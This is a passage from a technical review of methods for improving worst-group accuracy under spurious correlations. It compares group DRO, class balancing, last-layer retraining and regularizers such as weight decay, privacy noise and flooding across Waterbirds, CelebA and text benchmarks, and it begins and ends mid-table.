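| CivilComments | 0.0001, epoch 3 | 0.001, epoch 3 | 0.0001, epoch 3 | 0.001, epoch 4 |

On Waterbirds, group reweighting and group DRO did best with the heaviest weight decay tested and stopped within six epochs, while subsampling ran for about half of the 360 epochs. This fits the original advice for group DRO.

The CelebA results do not fit this pattern. The best group DRO run there used the lightest weight decay available and reached 86.9%, about the same as the 86.7% that Sagawa and colleagues got with a decay a thousand times stronger. Both used a learning rate of 0.00001, but Sagawa and colleagues had not tried this small rate with light decay. The five best group DRO runs on CelebA were within a point of one another, although their weight decays varied widely. Heavy decay therefore seems unnecessary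 on CelebA if the learning rate is small and training stops in time. Group reweighting was more sensitive to weight decay, and its five best runs there all used 0.1.

Idrissi and colleagues also argue that early-stopped reweighting is itself a kind of subsampling. The sampler draws examples with replacement and draws minority examples far more often than their share. After a few epochs, the network has seen every minority example but not every majority one. From a majority of $N$ examples, $k$ draws yield on average

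$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

different ones. For CelebA they put this at 44% of the majority, on the grounds that the best reweighted run stopped after three epochs. But 44% is what the formula gives after a single epoch. It gives about 83% after three, and about 97% after the 6.2 epochs that they list among the winning settings. The argument does better on Waterbirds, where the best run stopped after three epochs and would have drawn about 64% of the landbirds on land. Subsampling keeps only 1.6% of them. Early-stopped reweighting is at most a very mild form of subsampling, and something else must explain most of what stopping early does.

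Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Without them in the validation set, group DRO fell 14.9 points to 65.6%, even though it still used them in training. Ordinary training, which used them only for model selection, reached 73.5%. Subsampling was again the least affected, but it still lost 10.4 points, so even a method that hardly needs regularization needs group labels in the validation set for choosing a learning rate.

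### Balancing methods that collapse

Training data often lacks group labels, and balancing the classes is then an obvious substitute for balancing the groups. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of balancing classes: deleting examples from larger classes, sampling smaller classes more often, and giving smaller classes more weight in the loss. They trained ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent image network than ResNet50, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They did not stop early, and they trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual. They also used effectively no weight decay. It was set to 0.0001 with the AdamW optimizer and a learning rate of at most 0.00001, so the decay alone would shrink the parameters by no more than about 0.01% over the whole CelebA run.

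On CelebA and CivilComments, balancing the classes by sampling or by weighting raised worst-group accuracy at first, but the gain later disappeared. A poster by LaBonte and colleagues reports that by the end of training, these networks did no better than ones trained without balancing. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smallest group within the smaller class. In CelebA, blond men are a small part of the blond class, and balancing the classes means the network trains on each of their images much more often. Well-timed early stopping seems to prevent the collapse.

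This result is close to what the convergence theorems predict, although it concerns classes and does not test group DRO. It also helps explain why class reweighting looked good in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, who used group labels to choose the stopping epoch.

Deleting examples from the larger class did not cause the same kind of collapse, but it can shrink a group that is already small. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird, and cutting the landbirds by that factor leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. In CelebA, the larger class is people who are not blond, and it has nearly equal numbers of men and women. Deleting from it removes no examples from a small group and raises the share of blond men. Whether subsampling by class is safe therefore depends on which class contains the minority groups, and someone without group labels may not know that.

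LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that deletes part of the larger class and then samples the classes equally from the rest. It reached 81.1% on Waterbirds with a 2 to 1 class ratio after deletion, and 77.6% on CivilComments with a 3 to 1 ratio. On CelebA, plain deletion was still best, at 74.1%. Choosing among the methods by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, led to the same choices on all three datasets. This is more encouraging than the result from Idrissi and colleagues, who found that methods lost 10 to 25 points when selected by average accuracy.

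### Correcting the classifier after training

A network's final layer combines features from the earlier layers into a score for each class. The bias against small groups might be in the features or only in how the final layer combines them. If it is only in the final layer, the training of the earlier layers, which takes most of the compute, needs no change.

Some earlier results suggested that large models were themselves the problem. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports worst-group errors of 25.6% on CelebA and 26.6% on Waterbirds for reweighted models too small to fit the training data. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) reply that one can keep a large model and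 correct it after training, and they offer two ways to do so.

One alternative is to freeze the features and retrain the final layer, for example on data with part of the large groups removed. Another is to keep the whole network unchanged and use a different classification threshold for each value of the attribute. This relies on a finding by Menon and colleagues that the network's scores are shifted by a consistent amount from one group to another. Suppose a network gives most blond men a score near −1 for "blond" and most other men a score near −6. A threshold of zero misclassifies most of the blond men, but a threshold of −3 for men separates the two groups well. One can choose the threshold using the validation set. Unlike group DRO, this method requires knowing the attribute of every new example.

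Menon and colleagues found that both corrections were competitive with methods that change training, and that larger models could be better for the worst group after correction. Later results on model size are mostly consistent with this. LaBonte and colleagues found that, among pretrained networks that fit the training data perfectly, larger ones did up to 12 points better with the right class balancing. With the wrong balancing method or none, larger networks were no better or were worse. In *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?*, Roy, Maity and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple regression model that more parameters help the minority or at least do no harm. But the model's inputs have the same distribution in both groups, so nothing in it corresponds to the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

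Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, gave the strongest evidence that ordinary training learns the right features. They trained a ResNet50 on a version of Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on birds with the usual backgrounds and 93.7% on the same kind of birds against plain gray. Even for a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94% when the background was gray. The network had learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

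Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, follows from this:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, with no group labels.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels and subsample it until all groups are the same size.
3. Discard the final layer and fit a new one to the frozen features by logistic regression, with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes many of the weights to exactly zero.
4. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets and average the resulting weights.

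The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The group DRO figures come from earlier work.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Final layer refit on validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Final layer refit on training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Same, with minority groups left out of step 1 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
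| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Refitting the final layer on validation data matches group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, but it has the advantage of more data. On Waterbirds, the validation set adds 133 waterbirds on land to the 56 in the training set. When the final layer was refit on the training data instead, it did worse than group DRO on all four datasets, by 12 points on CivilComments.

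Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this loss to memorization. Once a network has memorized its 56 training images of waterbirds on land, their features no longer resemble those of new images of waterbirds on land, so a final layer fitted to them generalizes poorly. Leaving the minority groups out of the first step avoids this, and on CelebA it raised accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0% with no additional data. Fitting the training data perfectly therefore hurts this method too, and the remedy is to hold some data back. This may also be why Delzer and Bender gained so little on several datasets when they retrained final layers on images from the training set.

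Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness*, likewise found that different robust training methods learn practically identical features, and that the make-up of the data used for the correction matters most. However, networks sometimes discard useful features before the final layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the classifier to features from every layer.

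Every method in this family also depends on dividing the data into sensible subgroups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) report a broad evaluation on image and text tasks. They state that no method of reducing bias succeeds consistently, and they suspect that the choice of subgroups is a large part of the reason.

### Whether the final layer hides the regularization

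Deep feature reweighting uses neither early stopping nor heavy weight decay in the main network. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the decay from 0.001 to 0.01 on Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training dropped from 74.9% to 24.1%, much as it had for Sagawa and colleagues. Refitting the final layer raised it to 88.0%, still below the 92.9% that refitting achieved with the lighter decay.

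But the method does have a tuned penalty in step 3, so it has arguably moved the regularization to the final layer. Stromberg and colleagues describe the whole family as methods that use explicit or implicit regularization when they retrain. The penalty matters because the final layer of ResNet50 receives 2,048 features and the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 images. A linear classifier with that many features can usually fit that few examples perfectly.

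The penalty can't be the main reason the method works, though. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. The penalty therefore accounts for about 5 of the 18 points gained over ordinary training on Waterbirds, and about 2 of the 41 gained on CelebA. The runs without it may still have had a light $\ell_2$ penalty, which the software applies by default. Averaging several fits also steadies the result. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% and an average of three reached 88.6%.

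Replacing subsampling with balanced sampling did far more damage. When Kirichenko and colleagues refit the final layer on all the validation data and drew from each group equally often, CelebA fell to 67.7%. That version also lacked the penalty and the averaging, but the figures above suggest their absence explains only a few of the 20 points lost. The rest of the drop fits the argument about support vectors, since this layer really is linear. Waterbirds fell by less than 4 points with the same change, probably because its validation set is already fairly balanced.

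Freezing the earlier layers is also a constraint, and it might act as regularization whatever data one uses. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) had reported that retraining the final layer helps even when the held-out data are as imbalanced as the training data, which would mean that the retraining itself is useful. Hill and colleagues first guessed that gradient descent on fresh data leads to a max-margin classifier that treats groups more fairly, but their experiments did not support this. The final layer had not reached the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

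They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. They used no explicit penalty in the final layer. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ordinary networks on the held-out data. Retraining the final layer clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, a retrained final layer scored about as well as a whole network trained in the ordinary way at the same ratio, and the two scores had a correlation above 0.9.

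Hill and colleagues also explain the 2023 result. On Waterbirds, the earlier experiments had used part of the official validation set, which is much better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had started from networks trained with class-balanced sampling. The 2024 experiments showed that such networks are a poor starting point, so retraining had more to correct.

Retraining the final layer on equally imbalanced data did not help minority groups, so the benefit comes from balancing the data, not from training only a small layer. Stopping far short of the max-margin solution may still regularize the final layer somewhat, but Hill and colleagues did not need to tune a penalty to get the benefit.

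## Which regularization helps, how much, and whether it helps alone

Results from ordinary training suggest that regularization does not protect small groups by itself. Sagawa and colleagues found that the strong weight decay that worked well with group DRO lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Most experiments on whole networks combine heavy weight decay or early stopping with group DRO or some form of balancing, so they don't isolate the effect of regularization.

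### What a penalty does to ordinary training

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies this effect in a model simple enough to analyze exactly. Ridge regression fits a linear function by minimizing the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. Each input has a core part $c$ and a spurious part $s$, each made up of $d$ numbers. The label $y$ depends only on $c$ and noise, but $s$ is correlated with $c$.

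To measure how much a trained model $f$ relies on $s$, they swap in the core part $\tilde c$ of an unrelated example and compute

$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde c, s),\ y\big).$$

For a picture of a boat on blue water, this amounts to pasting a truck over the boat and checking whether the output still favors "boat". If the background doesn't affect the output, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero.

Their main theorem gives the value of $\mathcal{C}$ when $d$ and the number of examples $n$ are both large. It is close to

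$$\theta^{*\top}\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1} P_s\, \Sigma\,\theta^*, \qquad\text{where}\qquad 1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\theta^*$ holds the true coefficients (zero for every spurious feature), and $P_s$ keeps only the spurious coordinates. The effective penalty $\tau$ is larger than $\lambda$ when data are limited. Ridge regression with penalty $\tau$ would learn the coefficients $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\theta^*$ from unlimited data. The formula multiplies each spurious feature's learned coefficient by that feature's covariance with the label and sums the products.

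A small example shows how this depends on $\lambda$. Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, both $+1$ or $-1$, and they agree in 90% of examples, which makes their correlation 0.8. The label equals the core feature. With unlimited data, $\tau = \lambda$ and the weights are

$$w_c = \frac{\lambda + 0.36}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.64}, \qquad w_s = \frac{0.8\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.64}.$$

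| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | $\mathcal{C}$ | Spurious weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

With no penalty, the model puts no weight on the spurious feature. A penalty favors small weights, and spreading the prediction over two correlated features takes smaller weights than relying on one. $\mathcal{C}$ peaks at $\lambda = 0.6$ and then falls, but only because the whole output is shrinking; the ratio in the last column keeps rising toward 0.8. A classifier uses only the sign of the output, so the ratio matters more than $\mathcal{C}$, and the fall in $\mathcal{C}$ under a heavy penalty does not indicate robustness. If the spurious feature were twice as large ($\pm 2$), a very heavy penalty would make its contribution to the output 3.2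 times that of the core feature, and the classifier would be wrong on every example where the two disagree.

If the groups instead had equal weight, the two features would agree half the time, so their correlation would be zero and ridge regression would put no weight on the spurious feature at any $\lambda$.

In practice, people choose $\lambda$ by its effect on average performance. When data are limited and labels are noisy, some penalty lowers the average test loss. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the $\lambda$ with the lowest test loss lies in the range where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still rising. The proof requires enough examples per feature, and core features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Tuning for average loss therefore makes the model rely more on the spurious feature than it would with no penalty. This reliance helps average performance because a blue background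 is useful evidence for "boat" as long as most boats in the test data are on water.

Their image experiments agree with this. For Color-MNIST, they took 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones and colored them blue or red, with the color matching the digit more than 90% of the time. Around $\lambda = 0.1$, the test loss was still falling while $\mathcal{C}$ was rising, and $\mathcal{C}$ peaked only at about $\lambda = 10$.

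The CIFAR-10 experiment varied the data covariance instead. According to the theory, $\mathcal{C}$ tends to be larger when the core part nearly determines the spurious part, and when the spurious part has most of its variation in a few directions, as when all the backgrounds are a similar blue. Bombari and Mondelli used 10,000 images of boats and trucks, treated the central square as core and the rest as background, and added increasing amounts of noise to the background. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, more noise lowered $\mathcal{C}$ and raised the average test loss.

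Neural networks differ in one important way. An overparameterized two-layer network trained on the same two datasets still had a substantial $\mathcal{C}$ when $\lambda$ was close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a random features model, which passes the inputs through a wide layer of fixed random weights and trains only the output layer. With $p$ random features, it makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with the penalty

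$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\, p}\,\lambda,$$

where $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how nonlinear the layer is. The first term remains when $\lambda = 0$. A wide model can thus fit its training data with no explicit penalty and still predict like a regularized one, spurious feature included.

Linear regression can show that a penalty affects features unequally and that tuning it for average loss can favor the wrong feature. It is little help in deciding how much weight decay is "heavy" for ResNet50, because the linear model has no reweighting and does not learn features. With more examples than features, it also cannot memorize exceptions, which is how a large network fits the 56 waterbirds on land in its training set. The result for $\lambda = 0$ also assumes that the label is a linear function of the core part plus noise, and no such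 function is known for photographs of birds.

### Stopping early without reweighting

In the two-feature example, gradient descent starting from zero initially moves each weight in proportion to its feature's covariance with the label. After one small step, the spurious weight is 0.8 times the core weight, the same ratio that a very heavy penalty gives. The spurious weight returns to zero only with further training.

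Yang and Dziugaite (2023) prove a related result for neural networks in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. If the spurious feature has little noise relative to its strength, the network's output early in training depends almost entirely on that feature for most examples. This fits the 6.7% worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured after one epoch of ordinary training on Waterbirds. Because examples with and without the spurious feature produce clearly different outputs early in training, Yang and Dziugaite use those outputs to find the groups and then sample the rare ones more often.

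Regularized ordinary training can still do fairly well when its settings are chosen using a validation set with group labels. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, chose both the weight decay and the epoch this way and reached 73.0% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 42% for their ordinary network without regularization. Part of the gain may come from selecting a favorable epoch, since worst-group test accuracy fluctuated widely during training in their runs with balanced sampling.

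### Noise and balancing, separately and together

Kulynych and colleagues also ran one of the cleanest tests of whether regularization works alone. Their regularizer comes from *differential privacy*, a guarantee that no single training example has much influence on the finished model. The standard algorithm limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to their sum. They trained ResNet50 on CelebA for 50 epochs with and without this algorithm, and with and without sampling all groups equally often. The table shows percentage accuracy on blond men.

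| Training | Natural sampling, training | Natural sampling, test | Balanced sampling, training | Balanced sampling, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99 | 42 | 100 | 38 |
| Private | 41 | 29 | 96 | 85 |

In Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA results, neither group DRO nor strong weight decay improved worst-group accuracy on its own, but together they more than doubled it.

Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, found the same interaction with group DRO itself, without heavy weight decay. On CelebA, strict differential privacy widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups from 56 to 77 points under ordinary training but narrowed it from 51 to 6 points under group DRO.

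The difference narrowed mainly because the worst group improved, not because the best group got worse. Average accuracy lies between the best and worst groups' accuracies. With private group DRO it was 87.3%, so the worst group's accuracy was at least about 82%. Without privacy, the worst group's accuracy was at most 49%.

The combination was less successful elsewhere. Hansen and colleagues report that privacy narrowed group differences under group DRO on four of their five datasets. The exception was predicting stock volatility from recordings of earnings calls. On a set of American product reviews, where the difference did narrow, group DRO's overall score fell from 0.899 to 0.342 at the strictest privacy level, which is too low for the model to be useful to any group.

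Weight decay appears to matter more in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which covers methods that use masks to steer a network away from irrelevant parts of an image. On one complex dataset, the worst-group accuracy of four such methods depended on the strength of weight decay and hardly at all on how many training images had masks. Another method barely responded to weight decay. None of these methods is ordinary training, so the result doesn't contradict the CelebA tables, but it shows that the relative importance of the objective and the regularizer can vary.

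### Three conditions that regularization is meant to create

Accounts of why regularization helps group DRO tend to run together three different conditions:

- *Imperfect training accuracy*: the network misclassifies some training examples.
- *Non-zero training loss*: the network is less than certain about the correct labels, even if it gets them all right.
- *A small generalization gap*: each group's performance is about the same on training and test data.

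Group DRO needs training losses above zero to act on, and its improvements carry over to new examples when the gap between training and test loss is small. On this view, the method needs both conditions, and imperfect training accuracy is often a side effect.

The evidence is mostly consistent with this. When Kulynych and colleagues weighted the loss by group without regularizing, the model fit the training data almost perfectly, with 98% or 99% accuracy in every group, but test accuracy on blond men was only 49%. A small gap doesn't guarantee high test accuracy either. In the table above, private training with natural sampling left a gap of 12 points and test accuracy of 29%, while balanced sampling left a gap of 11 points and test accuracy of 85%.

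Delzer and Bender noticed that group DRO made their Squares classifiers less confident. On the version with two minority groups, it also lowered accuracy somewhat in the majority groups. Lower confidence means higher loss on examples the network gets right, so the drop in confidence is consistent with weight decay having raised losses that had been close to zero. It does not prove that this is why the minority groups improved.

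Differential privacy is interesting here because it provably controls the gap. Kulynych and colleagues show that with privacy level $\varepsilon$, the expected difference between training and test accuracy in any group represented in the training data is at most about

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The bound does not get worse for small groups, but it is very loose at realistic settings. It is 5 points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 46 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 76 at $\varepsilon = 2$, and the CelebA comparisons used $\varepsilon$ values from about 2 to 12. The small gaps in those experiments are therefore an empirical finding that the theorem does not guarantee. In further runs with ordinary training on CelebA, stronger weight decay and shorter training also narrowed the gap in worst-group accuracy.

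### Comparing the regularizers

Privacy requires both limiting the gradients and adding noise, but group robustness does not require privacy, so Kulynych and colleagues tried noise alone in place of weight decay. They compared noise and weight decay, each combined with group DRO, importance weighting and balanced sampling. UTKFace contains photographs of faces grouped by gender and race, and iNaturalist contains photographs of living things grouped by broad type. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

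| Method | Regularizer | CelebA | UTKFace | iNaturalist | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Weight decay | 84.5 | 85.2 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Group DRO | Noise | 83.3 | 87.5 | 56.4 | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Importance weighting | Weight decay | 89.0 | 86.5 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| Importance weighting | Noise | 88.5 | 88.5 | 70.9 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| Balanced sampling | Weight decay | 82.4 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 64.3 | 70.4 |
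| Balanced sampling | Noise | 84.9 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 70.8 |

Noise did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, usually by a few points, and much worse in one (group DRO on iNaturalist). It did better in all six comparisons on the two text datasets, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found no strength of weight decay that helped BERT on MultiNLI.

The ranking is uncertain. Kulynych and colleagues warn that validation and test accuracy differed by up to 5 points in their experiments, and only the CelebA figures average several data splits. They also selected the best epoch for every method, so the table compares two methods that were each added to early stopping. The table still gives decent evidence that weight decay has no special role.

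*Flooding* targets the training loss directly. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) proposes replacing the average loss $L$ with

$$|L - b| + b.$$

Flooding keeps the training loss near a chosen level $b$. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above $b$, but when it drops below $b$, the gradient changes sign and training pushes it back up. The network can still classify every training example correctly while its loss stays near $b$. In the paper's tests on standard image datasets, flooding usually complemented weight decay and early stopping.

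*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) compared flooding with other regularizers, using MinDiff instead of group DRO. MinDiff adds a penalty when a network's scores for positive examples differ between two groups, such as blond men and blond women. It has the same weakness as group DRO. On CelebA, a large network reached zero training loss after about 20,000 steps. It then identified every blond man and woman in the training data, so MinDiff had nothing left to correct.

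For each network, Veldanda and colleagues set separate classification thresholds for men and women so that the shares of blond men and blond women the network missed differed by at most 10 percentage points. The table gives the resulting test error, in percent, for networks of three widths. Networks wider than about 11 could fit all the training photographs.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
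|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.05 | 6.28 | 6.30 | 5.49 |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

In the widest network, flooding and early stopping performed about equally well. Weight decay was harder to set because the value that helped depended on the network's width. A value of 0.1 helped at width 19 but hurt at width 64, where 0.001 helped. At width 19, 0.001 made almost no difference. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay both helped a lot and flooding helped only a little. Smaller batches, which make gradients noisier, helped only in networks barely large enough to fit the data.

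Flooding may have done poorly on Waterbirds because it controls only the average loss, not how the loss is spread across examples. An average of 0.05 could mean a loss of about 4.3 on each of the 56 waterbirds on land and zero loss on every other example.

Veldanda and colleagues tested the regularizers only in combination with MinDiff, so the table doesn't show how much MinDiff contributed and how much the regularizers would have done alone. The error in the table is also for all the photographs, rather than only those in the worst group.

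### Strength depends on the learning rate

In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) tested group DRO with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay while evaluating their own method. These are four of the nine results, as worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 53.39 | 58.21 |
| 0.001 | 58.29 | 49.25 |

The same weight decay added almost 5 points at the lower learning rate and subtracted 9 at the higher one. Without decay, raising the learning rate helped as much as adding decay did at the lower rate. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues that large learning rates can make networks more robust by themselves, and the first column is consistent with that. Perhaps the two are partial substitutes, and using both regularizes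 too much.

That explanation cannot hold in general. At the higher learning rate, weight decay hurt group DRO but raised the worst-group accuracy of invariant risk minimization, another method that uses group labels, from 51.12% to 60.50%.

This sweep provides little evidence about large networks, because Feng and colleagues froze a pretrained image model and trained only a small classifier on its output. The classifier has one hidden layer of 64 units and about 115,000 parameters, fewer than the number of training photographs in CelebA. Every run also used early stopping, so even the runs in the column without weight decay were regularized. The group labels came from a vision-language model and contained mistakes.

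The scores are averages over four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) and NICO++ (60 kinds of objects in different surroundings). The test groups in NICO++ are surroundings that do not appear in the training data, a situation group DRO was not designed for.

The results are also noisy. Over three runs, the baseline of 53.39% had a standard deviation of 2.87 points. When Feng and colleagues varied the number of segments the frozen model divides each picture into from five to nine, group DRO's score moved between 50.3% and 59.4% with no clear trend. This range is as large as the effect of weight decay in either direction, so the weight decay sweep shows little more than that a strength of 0.1 is not reliably good.

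Other recommended strengths depend just as much on their settings. Fodeh and colleagues found a useful range of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 for their variant of group DRO, often with stronger values when there were more groups or sparser ones. In plain gradient descent, $\lambda$ determines where training would eventually settle, but how fast the penalty shrinks the parameters depends on $\lambda$ times the learning rate. Because Sagawa and colleagues lowered the learning rate when they raised $\lambda$, the shrinkage per step grew only 100-fold on both Waterbirds and CelebA. A value of $\lambda$ from one paper is therefore of little use in another setup without the learning rate and training length that went with it.

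### An experiment that would separate the conditions

A better test would train the same overparameterized network with the ordinary objective and with group DRO, using flooding, gradient noise and weight decay in turn. It would fix the learning rate and number of steps, turn off early stopping, and set each regularizer's strength so that the average training loss ended at the same value. It would record training accuracy, training loss and the generalization gap for every group.

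If non-zero loss is what matters, group DRO should beat ordinary training by about the same margin under all three regularizers. If the gap matters more, group DRO's lead should be largest where the gap is smallest, and flooding would probably do worst. Repeating the flooding runs at a level low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly would show whether imperfect training accuracy matters. None of the comparisons above holds training loss equal across regularizers.

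## What group robustness costs in average accuracy

Strong regularization and the group DRO objective can each lower average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' results let us separate the two effects because they cover ordinary training, ordinary training with strong regularization, and group DRO with strong regularization. The table gives average test accuracy in percent, with the change from the previous column in parentheses.

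| Regularization | Dataset | Ordinary, standard settings | Ordinary, regularized | Group DRO, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 95.7 (−1.6) | 96.6 (+0.9) |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 94.8 | 95.8 (+1.0) | 93.5 (−2.3) |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 93.8 (−3.5) | 93.2 (−0.6) |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.6 (−0.2) | 91.8 (−2.8) |
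| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.8 (+0.3) | 81.4 (−1.4) |

Group-robust training lowers average accuracy by a total of 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. On Waterbirds the drop comes mainly from regularization, and on CelebA and MultiNLI it comes from the training objective.

With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, group DRO had the higher average accuracy of the two regularized networks. Its worst-group accuracy was 63 points higher, and if the worst group was waterbirds on land for both networks, that gain alone would add 0.7 points to the average. On CelebA, a 49-point gain for blond men would add only 0.4 points. The average fell by 2.3 points, so the other groups together must have lowered it by about 2.7. The network probably misclassified more non-blond people as blond.

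How much of the drop in average accuracy is attributed to the objective and how much to regularization depends on which is changed first. Under standard settings, switching from ordinary training to group DRO changes average accuracy by at most half a point on any of the three datasets, so if the objective changes first, nearly all of the drop appears when regularization is added. On CelebA, strong weight decay raised average accuracy by 1.0 point under ordinary training and lowered it by 1.2 points under group DRO, so the drop there comes from combining the two and can't be assigned to either alone.

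### Group adjustments

Strong weight decay still left a much larger generalization gap for waterbirds on land than for the other birds. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a rough estimate of each group's gap to its training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \left(L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant tuned on the validation set. The square root comes from statistical bounds on overfitting, many of which shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. On Waterbirds the best value was $C = 2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Group DRO then treats the two groups as equally bad when the training loss is 0.23 lower for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land.

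The added term does not depend on the model's parameters, so it changes only the group weights. These weights have little effect when the model fits the training data perfectly, so the term can't replace regularization.

With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C = 4$ it overcorrected, improving the small groups at the expense of the large ones. Compared with ordinary training under standard settings, group DRO lost 0.7 points of average accuracy without the adjustment and 3.6 with it, so most of the loss came from the adjustment. On CelebA, where the gaps differ less between groups, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% and lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 93.4%.

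A more recent method uses the same scaling to prepare the model for changes within small groups. It lets an adversary alter the internal features of each training example by up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, call this rule heuristic and instead learn a separate limit for each group from validation data. They also learn a parameter $\eta$ that controls how close the group weights stay to equal. At $\eta = 0$ the weights move freely, as in group DRO, and as $\eta$ grows, training approaches an equal average over the groups.

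### When the trade pays off

Sagawa and colleagues tuned weight decay, stopping epoch and, for group DRO, the adjustment in their benchmark. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with binomial standard errors in parentheses.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Importance weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0 (0.2) | 95.1 (0.3) | 93.5 (0.3) |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
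| CelebA | Average | 94.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) | 92.9 (0.2) |
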